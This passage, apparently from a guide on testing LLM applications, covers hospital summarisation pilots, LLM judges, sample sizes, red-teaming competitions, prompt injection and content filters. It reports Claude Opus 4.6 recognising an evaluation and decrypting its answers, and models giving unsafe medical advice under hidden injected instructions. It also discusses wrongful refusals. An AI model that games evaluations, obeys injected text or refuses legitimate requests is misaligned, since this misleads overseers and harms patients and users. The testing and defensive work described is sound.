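Before the pilot, Changi General Hospital measured the quality of summaries with a popular open-source score. Scores of this kind may weight every claim equally, so a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong could still score well if the rest is right, even though that number could change when the patient's next examination takes place. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe added separate checks on eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and on the final recommendation, and compared this approach with the hospital's original score.

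Tookitaki's tester, Resaro, measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the facts in the assistant's output that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts the output should include that it does include. An assistant that correctly mentions one suspicious payment and leaves out nine others has 100% precision and 10% recall. An investigator needs both figures because an invented payment and a missing one lead to different mistakes.

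Some metrics are narrower than their names suggest. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how PwC, the bank's tester, assessed robustness by generating several emails from the same client data and measuring how similar their content was. This would reveal an inconsistent tool, but a tool that put the same wrong figure in every email would score highly. PwC also measured how often the emails contradicted the client data or added information not in it, and the similarity score would mean little without those checks.

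The hospital's error rate also depends on the denominator it chooses. Suppose it tests the tool on 300 reports, 60 of which recommend follow-up, and the tool misses three of those recommendations. An error rate of 1% across all 300 reports would be accurate, but 5% is the better measure of this risk because the tool could only miss a recommendation in the 60 reports that contained one. For invented intervals, the denominator should be the other 240 reports, because the tool can only invent a recommendation where the report has none.

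### Obtaining test data

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Standard benchmarks were rarely useful, because no public set of questions covers one bank's email policy or one airport's shops and transit rules. Testers used benchmarks mostly for risks that are similar across applications, such as toxic language or insecure code.

Past records are the obvious alternative, and Changi General Hospital had plenty, but its specialists still had to review them and write down the correct facts and recommendation for each case. Tookitaki had no usable client data. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) lists what Resaro made instead: 200 alerts in English, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 deliberately damaged with typing errors, missing values and absurdities such as negative ages. Invented data can cover cases that have not happened yet, but its creators may omit kinds of messy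 data they have never seen. A mixture is usually better. In a separate project, Resaro tested a search assistant for Singapore Airlines with 2,800 questions. About a third were versions of the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms, and the rest were wholly synthetic, according to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*.

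The hospital has years of old reports, but testing the tool on them could give misleading results in several ways. Clinicians need to label each report from its text, without looking at what happened next. Using the appointments that staff booked as the right answers would be easier, but staff sometimes missed a recommendation. The tool would then be marked wrong for finding that recommendation and marked right for missing it too.

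Old reports also contain few examples of anything rare. If 2% of letters are in other languages, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, which is too few to measure the tool's error rate on them. The hospital can collect 100 such letters and report their error rate separately. If the tool gets 10% of those letters wrong and 1% of the others, its overall error rate in normal use is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Pooling the 100 letters with 300 ordinary reports would give about 3.3%, because those letters would make up a quarter of the test instead of 2%. A patient whose letter is in another language could not learn from either overall figure that the tool gets one in ten such letters wrong.

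Test data can also leak into the tool's design. The hospital already knows to remove booked appointments from the files, but a less obvious leak occurs when the team adjusts the tool's instructions until it does well on certain reports and then uses the same reports for the final test. SoftServe suspected, but had not confirmed, something like this at Changi General Hospital, where the application's instructions might have fitted the test cases too closely. The usual precaution is to set some reports aside until the design is finished. A leak then appears as a lower score on those reports. If the tool gets 99% of dates right on the reports used during design and 93% on those set aside, the hospital should believe the lower figure.

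### What medical benchmarks add

A benchmark for a whole subject covers far more situations than one hospital could test on its own. HealthBench, OpenAI's physician-written evaluation from 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,500 criteria, with a separate set for each conversation. An answer might gain points for advising emergency care or lose them for stating a doubtful diagnosis as certain. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which focuses on tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot, including writing and documentation.

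The hospital could use such a benchmark to choose between two models, or to find out whether a cheaper one gives poor advice in uncertain cases. It would learn little about whether the tool reads the second page of a badly scanned letter, because the benchmark has none of the hospital's letters, guidelines or instructions. The questions in a public benchmark may also have been in the model's training data. Reports that the hospital receives after the model's release cannot have been.

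### Choosing who or what scores the output

Most testers in the pilot used both people and LLM judges, with experts checking a sample of the judge's decisions. The AI Verify Foundation's table of methods lists 14 applications that used human review and 13 that used LLM judges, while its text reverses the two numbers. The discrepancy hardly matters given this overlap.

Simple code is better than a clinician or an LLM judge when the right answer has a fixed form. Code can check a date thousands of times at almost no cost and give the same result every time. It can still contain mistakes, as SoftServe found when its version of the medical guidelines omitted a few unusual cases. An LLM judge is more useful for questions that code cannot answer and that clinicians have little time to answer thousands of times, such as whether a summary leaves out something important.

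Getting an automated judge to agree with experts takes work. At Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI built three judges, one each for false answers, toxic language and needless refusals. The judge for false answers split each reply into claims and looked for support for each one in the airport's own information. Over three or four rounds, the firm compared the judges' verdicts with what the airport wanted and adjusted the judges, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). People then reviewed a sample of conversations from every topic.

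Even a well-adjusted judge makes mistakes, and they can distort an error rate badly. Imagine that the hospital's judge examines 1,000 summaries and marks 80 of them, or 8%, as wrong. To interpret this, the hospital needs two facts about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong summaries that it catches, here 90%. Its specificity is the share of correct summaries that it passes, here 95%, which means that it wrongly flags the other 5%. If p is the true share of wrong summaries, the judge's flags come from two groups:

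0.08 = 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives a formula that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%

So about 35 of the 1,000 summaries are wrong. The judge flags about 32 of them, along with about 48 correct ones. More than half of its flags are false alarms, even though it passes about 95% of the correct summaries, because correct summaries far outnumber wrong ones.

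The corrected figure depends on how accurately the hospital has estimated sensitivity and specificity. If it measured specificity on 200 correct summaries and the judge wrongly flagged ten, the true specificity could plausibly be between about 91% and 97%. At 97% the corrected error rate would be nearly 6%. At 91% the formula gives an impossible negative rate, which means only that all 80 flags could be false alarms. Checking 2,000 correct summaries would narrow the corrected error rate to roughly 2.4% to 4.5%, but clinicians who had read that many would have little need for the judge in this test. The effort makes more sense if the hospital will use the judge again each time the tool changes, though it would still have to recheck the judge because a new version of the tool may make different mistakes.

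Sensitivity is harder to measure because wrong summaries are scarce. At a true error rate of 3.5%, a random sample of 200 would contain only about seven. The hospital could create more by deleting the follow-up from correct summaries or changing the date. These planted errors may be easier to spot than the tool's own, which would overstate the judge's sensitivity. A simpler method is to have clinicians read all 80 flagged summaries and a random few hundred of the 920 that passed. This estimates the error rate directly and also identifies actual mistakes, which the formula cannot do.

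A judge can also share the faults of the model it is judging. British doctors often write "3/12" to mean three months. If the tool reads this as the third of December and the judge runs on the same model, the judge may make the same mistake and approve the date. In the pilot's report, Leigh Bates of PwC lists this as a risk when both come from the same model family, but adds that PwC had not observed it in its own assessments. One sign of a shared fault is that clinicians repeatedly find the same type of error in summaries the judge has passed. Using a different developer's model as the judge should help, but people still need to check because both models may have learned from similar text.

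### Testing the steps inside the application

At Changi General Hospital, SoftServe checked the application's facts and recommendations separately. Its most useful finding was that the application sometimes got a fact wrong and still recommended the right interval. This can happen because the guidelines use several criteria, and more than one combination can lead to the same interval. A test of recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes, even though the same mistake could lead to the wrong interval for another patient.

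The hospital's tool could do something similar with dates. Suppose a patient has a scan on 1 March, and a letter arrives on 8 March recommending a repeat scan in three months. The correct date is 1 June. The tool wrongly counts from the day the letter arrived and treats a month as four weeks, so it suggests 31 May. The two mistakes nearly cancel out, and any sensible test would accept the date. If the letter recommended a repeat scan in 12 months, the same mistakes would give a date about three weeks early.

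To find such faults, the hospital can have the tool output each step separately: the sentence with the recommendation, the date of the scan, the interval, and the final date. Code can then check the final date calculation exactly, and clinicians can concentrate on whether the tool found the right sentence. SoftServe also recommended attaching the original text behind each fact so that a reviewer can compare the two quickly. This would help testers before the launch and clinicians after it.

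When an application searches for information, testers also need to check the search and how the model uses the results. In the Singapore Airlines project, Resaro first measured whether the final answers were correct. It then measured whether the search had found the necessary documents, whether it had returned irrelevant ones, and whether the answer kept to the information in the documents. A wrong answer about visas might come from a missing document or from the model failing to use the right one, and the airline would fix each fault in a different part of the application. The hospital's tool looks up follow-up guidelines, so it could have either fault.

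A hospital can manage this sort of testing, at least on the scale of the pilot. The work at Changi General Hospital took about 30 hours. Tookitaki and Resaro spent about 150 hours between them, while Standard Chartered and PwC spent about 620, much of it on creating data and turning the bank's requirements into instructions for the judge. Running the models cost little in all three cases. Standard Chartered and PwC also needed considerable time for contracts and internal risk reviews before testing, and a public hospital probably would too.

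### The Starter Kit and the size of a test

IMDA turned much of this experience into voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Published in January after a consultation that drew feedback from more than 60 companies, it covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and hostile prompts. The consultation draft, released with the pilot's report, had left out bias. For each risk, the guidance covers tests of the application's final output first, then tests of its components, the approach SoftServe had used at Changi General Hospital. IMDA declines to set a single pass mark for all applications, because a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a customer-service chatbot. Changi Airport had also lacked a pass mark in the pilot, because no accepted standard existed for how well a public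 chatbot should resist attack.

IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. These numbers are reasonable for finding common faults but much too small to show that a serious fault is rare.

If clinicians check 300 of the tool's summaries, chosen at random, and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is at most about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 summaries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a rate of 0.5%, this result would be fairly common. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n after n random cases without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

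For a hospital that receives 4,000 reports a month, a rate of 1% would mean 40 serious errors a month. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors. If it found one serious error among the 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to the kind of report in the sample. If 15 of the 300 were handwritten, finding no serious errors in those 15 would still leave an upper limit of about 18% for handwritten reports.

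| Checked cases with no failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 (IMDA's suggestion for a narrow topic) | About 6% |
| 100 (roughly the test at Changi General Hospital) | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

SoftServe concluded that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports, and mentioned 1,000 as a possible number for estimating accuracy in practice.

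A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit understates how many prompts it takes to find a rare failure. It repeats a claim from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI in the pilot's report, that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would expect one such failure on average and would have only about a 63% chance of seeing any. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. The corrected figure strengthens the conclusion both sources draw, that testers can't find very rare failures by brute force and have to look for them deliberately.

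The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Under the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) rules, participants receive no certificate, and test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester unless they agree otherwise. Outsiders will therefore learn more about how to test as more cases are published, but they won't be able to tell which methods found the most faults.

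### When the model recognises a test

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and Anthropic described such a case in March 2026. While answering difficult research questions on the web, its model Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that it was probably in an evaluation, worked out which one, and then found and decrypted the answers.

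The hospital's tool cannot browse the web, and there is no obvious reason why a model would treat a follow-up date in a test differently from a real one. The risk that it behaves differently when tested is therefore lower than in tests of deception or sabotage, where a model could pass by behaving well only when it appears to be observed. The hospital can still easily remove common signs of a test, such as patients called "Test Patient", unnaturally tidy text or instructions that mention an evaluation. To check whether these features affect the results, it can run the same 300 reports once with them and once in the exact form that live reports take. If the tool makes errors in 2% of the first set and 5% of the second, the difference might arise because the model recognized the test or because the live format is untidier. Either way, the hospital should use 5% as its estimate of the error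 rate in live use.

A better check is to run the tool on live reports without showing staff its output. For a month, the tool processes every incoming report while staff work as usual. Clinicians then examine each case in which the tool and the staff chose different dates. Some of these disagreements will be staff mistakes, which gives the hospital an estimate of how well it manages without the tool, something it probably lacked. Because the reports are new and in their normal form, leaked answers and artificial test cases cannot inflate the tool's measured accuracy. The comparison misses errors that the tool and the staff both made, so someone should also read a random sample of the cases in which they agreed.

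### Observing the people who use it

In a silent run, no one relies on the tool. To find out what happens when clinicians do, the hospital can use the design of the trials in the previous section. It recruits 20 clinicians and gives each 30 old reports, with the tool available for a randomly chosen half. That makes 300 readings with the tool and 300 without. If a third of the reports contain a recommendation, each group includes about 100 chances to miss one.

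If clinicians miss eight recommendations without the tool and five with it, the tool appears to help, but a difference between eight and five out of 100 could easily be chance, and the hospital would need a much larger trial to be confident. If the tool alone misses three, clinicians may sometimes be overlooking or rejecting its correct suggestions. Because no real patient is involved, the hospital can also plant wrong dates in 20 of the summaries and count how many the clinicians accept. If they accept 12, the hospital cannot rely on clinicians to catch the tool's mistakes.

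Some hospitals have published results from real use. In December 2024, Singapore General Hospital introduced PEACH, a chatbot that helps doctors assess patients before surgery. *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe*, an account by SingHealth, the group that runs the hospital, reports that a first study of 240 interactions found about 98% of the recommendations accurate. With 240 cases, that result is compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 5%. The clinic sees about 25,000 patients a year, so if doctors followed every recommendation, errors could affect between 250 and 1,250 patients a year. A later study of 270 patient assessments appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to SingHealth's *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments*. The later study is more informative about daily use, but 270 assessments is still a small sample for detecting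 rare harm.

Other studies measure the effect on staff. Doctors at Stanford Medicine reported less mental strain and burnout when they reviewed discharge summaries drafted by an in-house AI tool, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. But a tool that makes work easier may also lead doctors to stop checking its drafts, so the hospital should measure errors at the same time.

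The largest of these field studies comes from Kenya, where Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. The tool runs inside the patient record and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician decides how to respond. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared visits by clinicians with and without the tool, covering nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the tool.

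OpenAI's involvement is a reason for some caution, and the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes, perhaps because the avoided errors were mostly minor or because most patients with common complaints recover anyway. The study also found that clinicians often left red signals unresolved early on, and Penda had to train them, appoint colleagues to encourage them to use the tool, and track how each clinician responded. A hospital that measured its own tool only in the first weeks, before taking these steps, could conclude that a useful tool made no difference.

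## Adversarial testing and filters against misuse

The tests in the previous section detect mistakes that nobody tried to cause. An attacker looks for the one letter in thousands that makes the tool fail, so the error rate on ordinary reports is a poor predictor of how often an attacker would succeed. The hospital can learn more from a red-team exercise, and may then want filters to block some of the attacks that worked.

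### Running a red-team exercise

The team first lists the forbidden outcomes, in terms specific enough that two people would agree on whether one had happened. A tester can check whether "the summary leaves out a follow-up that the report recommends", but "unsafe output" is too vague. The hospital's list might also include a summary that contains a false date, another patient's details, or a note telling the clinician that there is no need to open the original.

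Next, the team lists who might want these things to happen and what each could see and change. A patient who wants an earlier scan can send a letter. A private clinic that wants more referrals can put the same text in hundreds of letters. A resentful employee may know the tool's instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which a user types the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in other material. Testers who only type into a chat box would miss instructions hidden in letters, which are the hospital's main exposure.

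The exercise needs subject experts as well as security specialists. A radiologist knows that a missing follow-up for a small lung nodule is easy to overlook, because nothing else in the report looks alarming. A security specialist might try to cause a more dramatic error that any clinician would notice. Once the experts have written 20 hostile letters, software can produce 50 variations of each, for 1,000 attempts in total. Developers automate much of their own testing similarly. OpenAI's GPT-Red model generates attacks, and Anthropic uses a program that tries and combines techniques already known to work.

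The team then grades each successful attack by severity. In a study of medical chatbots described below, five clinicians agreed on grades by considering the likely consequences, whether the harm was reversible and whether regulators warned against the treatment. The hospital could also consider whether staff would notice and how easily the attacker could repeat the attack. It should define the grades before the attacks begin, because a team that has just found an embarrassing fault may be tempted to call it minor.

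After fixing a fault, the team needs to retest with the original attacks, new attacks designed to get round the fix, and ordinary reports to check that the fix hasn't broken anything. Without testing, a team could mistake a fix that does very little for a solution. When Anthropic tested its browser agent with the model Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without added safeguards, 7.6% with an older set and 1.4% with an improved set.

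### What red-team exercises have found

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan hosted what the organisers called the largest public red-teaming competition to date. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support, with agents built on 22 models whose names participants could not see. Each agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow. Participants tried to make it leak confidential information, adopt a goal that overrode its safety rules, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. In one scenario, they had to get the agent to disclose another patient's medical records. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from public institutes settled appeals that needed closer review.

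Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The hospital's tool is exposed to hidden attacks because it reads outside material all day.

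*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition on newer models, in which all the attacks used hidden instructions. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. This condition fits the hospital's case well, because a summary with the follow-up removed looks like the summary of a report that never had one. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios differed from those of 2025, so comparing the two competitions does not show how much models improved.

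The 0.5% rate is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded, so it does not imply that 20 of the hospital's 4,000 monthly reports would hijack its tool. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas real attackers usually know less. But a real attacker may need to succeed only once, and participants beat even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

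Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A hospital that can obtain only a few known attacks should therefore ask for ones that work against a strong model. The organisers published their test environment without most of the attacks, but offer to run the full set on request.

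The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office ran a pilot with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, on two possible uses of AI in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three well-known models with fictional patients. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025).

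The figure of 800 is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations the participants had or how serious the findings were, and the department did not name the models. The test sets that the department planned to build from the findings and use on future suppliers may be the pilot's more lasting product. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller exercise that Humane Intelligence ran with Singapore's IMDA in November 2024. More than 50 people from nine countries searched four models' answers in languages other than English for cultural stereotypes, which people who live with them are more likely to recognise than hired hackers are.

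Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, prepared their own attacks instead of recruiting people to invent them. They wrote 12 conversations in which a simulated patient asks for treatment, and chose an unsuitable recommendation for each, such as an opioid for a cough or thalidomide in pregnancy. Partway through each conversation, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message. Some used details of the patient's case to make the recommendation seem reasonable, and others supplied invented medical evidence. The researchers ran each conversation three times on each of three small, cheap models, with and without the attack.

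The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations and in only 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice remained two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. A much smaller test in October 2025 included five trials of the thalidomide case on each of three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. In that test, the attacker was assumed to control software in the patient's browser and could rewrite what the patient typed. Few attackers have that much power, so the results are better evidence of what an attack could do than of how likely one is.

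| Exercise | Who attacked | What the result is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent challenge | Almost 2,000 participants | User sessions | 12.7% |
| 2025 agent challenge | The same people | Individual attempts | About 3.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 participants | Individual attempts | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Military medicine pilot | Over 200 participants, including clinicians | No total published | Over 800 findings |
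| Lee and colleagues | Researchers with prepared attacks | Simulated conversations | 94.4% |

Attack success rates from competitions include thousands of failed experiments by people still learning what works, whereas Lee and colleagues used attacks they had already designed. Anyone quoting one of these percentages to a hospital board should say what it is a percentage of.

### Newer models and added defences

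The best results have improved since, but the differences between models remain large. In a test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, and is quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says more generally that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model, because robustness does not simply rise with capability.

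A model's failure rate still depends on how an attack arrives. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A supplier could truthfully quote only the direct-attack rate to a hospital, even though the hospital should care about the indirect-attack rate.

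Smaller models can be far more vulnerable to attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in compliance documents. On average, they succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Four types of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have worked far more often to bring the average to 10.7%. A hospital that ran a small model on its own machines to protect patient data could be making its tool much easier to hijack.

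Defences outside the model can help as much as a better model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without added protection, and that none succeeded in 129 scenarios with two extra layers. One layer scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. By the rule of three, zero failures in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, and attackers will also invent attacks unlike those tested. The hospital can scan its letters too, and it has already limited what a successful attack could do by giving the tool no way to book appointments.

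### How filters work

An input classifier examines a message before the model answers it, and an output classifier examines the answer. A system may need both, because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer, and an attacker may disguise a question so well that its purpose is clear only from the answer. When a classifier flags a message or an answer, the system can block or alter the answer, end the session or send the case to a person.

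The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to build a filter. The simplest is to give a language model a written instruction, such as to decide whether a text contains harmful content. This is quick to set up and easy to change, but running a second model on every message costs money and slows the answers. A classifier trained for the job is usually cheaper to run but takes longer to make. Anthropic wrote rules that defined both permitted and restricted content, generated artificial examples of each, and trained its classifiers on them. The permitted examples help a classifier learn not to treat every mention of a virus as suspicious. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, is the cheapest to run, but a hospital renting a model over the internet normally can't use one because it has no access to that activity.

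An attacker can get past a classifier that checks one message at a time by splitting a forbidden request into steps that each look innocent, or by spreading the steps over several accounts. Checking the whole conversation helps when the steps are all in one conversation, but only the company that hosts the accounts can do much about steps spread across them.

### Writing a policy for one sector

A deployer can choose which topics its own filter forbids instead of accepting a laboratory's list. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a trained classifier with 12 billion parameters, lets its users change the categories it looks for. A deployer can also write its own policy and have a general open-weight model classify content against it.

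If a poisons information service built a chatbot for doctors in emergency departments, a general filter would flag most of the questions the doctors asked.

| Request | What a general chatbot might do | What the poisons service needs |
|---|---|---|
| The dose of a common painkiller that endangers a small child | Give a vague warning or refuse | A precise answer, quickly |
| Signs and treatment of nerve-agent exposure | Possibly block it as a weapons topic | A full answer |
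| How to make a nerve agent | Block it | Block it |
| How to poison someone without detection | Block it | Block it and alert the toxicologist on duty |
| Details of another hospital's patient | Have no specific rule | Block it unless the doctor is treating that patient |

The policy has to define each category, give examples from both sides of the boundary and state what happens to messages in each category. Specialists should write it. For example, US government nuclear experts helped Anthropic write the policy for a classifier on nuclear weapons. Before testing the classifier, the service could have two toxicologists label the same 200 messages separately. If they disagree on 30, the policy is probably too unclear for any classifier to follow reliably. They can rewrite the unclear parts and test the classifier on a fresh set of messages.

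The service cannot loosen the developer's filters through its own policy. If the rented model refuses to discuss nerve agents, putting a more permissive classifier in front of it makes no difference. The service would have to ask the developer for different access or use an open-weight model. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that developers might give verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, in exchange for identity checks and perhaps closer monitoring. A poisons service could make a similar case for access.

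### Why most alarms are false

Most flags from the hospital's LLM judge were false alarms because wrong summaries were rare. Harmful messages can be far rarer, which makes the problem worse for a filter. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

Harmful messages flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Harmless messages flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 = about 5,000

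The filter raises about 5,100 alarms, and fewer than 2% of them are real. If a person needs five minutes to review each one, reviewing them all will take about 425 hours, of which eight go to real cases.

The same filter would look much better under heavy attack. If 10,000 of the million messages were harmful, it would flag 9,500 of them and about 4,950 harmless ones, so roughly two alarms in three would be real. A supplier that tests its filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages can report an even higher proportion of real alarms. The deployer has to redo the calculation with its own estimate of how rare harmful messages are.

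A second check on the flagged messages can remove most of the false alarms. It handles only about 5,100 messages, so it can be slower and more thorough than the first filter, for example by using a stronger model and reading the whole conversation. Suppose it keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful messages.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
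|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 95 | About 5,000 | Under 2% |
| Second check that keeps 2% of the false alarms | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |
| Second check that keeps 20% of the false alarms | About 86 | About 1,000 | 8% |

With the better of these second checks, a person has about 186 alarms to review, which takes less than 16 hours, but the check misses nine or ten cases in addition to the five that the first filter missed. As the table's last row illustrates, a model that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages may wrongly flag far more of the messages that a similar model has already wrongly flagged. The deployer should therefore test the second check on messages that the first filter has flagged.

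How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged reports. If the hospital scans its 4,000 monthly reports for hidden instructions and wrongly flags 0.5%, staff have to read about 20 reports a month without the tool's help. That is little extra work for the protection, even if a real attack comes only once in several years. But genuine medical letters sometimes contain phrases that resemble an attack, such as "please disregard our previous report". Such a correction may be the most important letter of the day, so the hospital should send flagged reports straight to a clinician and never leave them in a quarantine folder.

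### Measuring wrongful refusals

If the filter in the example blocks messages as soon as it flags them, about 5,000 people with legitimate requests will get no answer. If it waits for the good second check, the number falls to about 100. Wrong flags can also be concentrated on one topic, which the overall rate doesn't show. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages are about poisoning, and the filter wrongly flags 2,000 of them and 3,000 of the others. Its overall rate of wrong flags is still 0.5%, but it wrongly blocks one in five messages about poisoning.

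The deployer should send a set of legitimate questions that resemble forbidden ones through the whole application, because counting blocked messages would miss any cases where the model refuses without triggering the filter. Changi Airport's testers measured needless refusals for the same reason. A vague answer can also count as a refusal. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, counts an answer as a refusal if it offers only general background or safer alternatives instead of the information requested.

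BioTIER includes 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Both sets are needed because a model could do well on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, reports that its model refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Another model, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests.

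Even the interpretation of these two scores depends on who the users are. BioTIER applies a policy for general users, and 149 of its high-risk requests concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Beam refused 67.3% of those, which improves its benchmark score, but some of the same refusals would be failures for a hospital's virology laboratory. A sector that uses such a benchmark should have its own experts reclassify the requests.

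### Whether these defences neglect everyday harm

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on safeguards concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI. Many more people will receive bad advice about a medicine than will encounter an AI-assisted weapon, so a critic could fairly object that the laboratories have focused on the wrong risks. The medical study by Lee and colleagues gives this objection some support. They got models to recommend red ginseng where it was unsuitable, including to patients with cancer or bleeding, in all 45 attempts. The only scenario that any model refused every time was thalidomide in pregnancy, which Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three attempts.

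Three refusals by one old model are weak evidence of how safety training works, and the other two models recommended thalidomide every time. A model might also reasonably treat ginseng as less dangerous than thalidomide. Wrongful refusals are better support for the objection. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that attempts to make models resist attacks can also make them refuse legitimate medical questions, so protecting against rare disasters can make an everyday service worse.

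Developers could not write the rules for everyday harm. Whether "repeat in three months" is dangerous advice depends on the scan, the patient and the hospital's guidelines, and a general filter that blocked every questionable interval would block many correct ones. The hospital can decide what counts as an error in its own summaries and use the same techniques to look for it. In the military pilot, which had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, participants used red-teaming to look for bias in medical answers. Developers still have to deal with the rare harms that no single customer could prevent.

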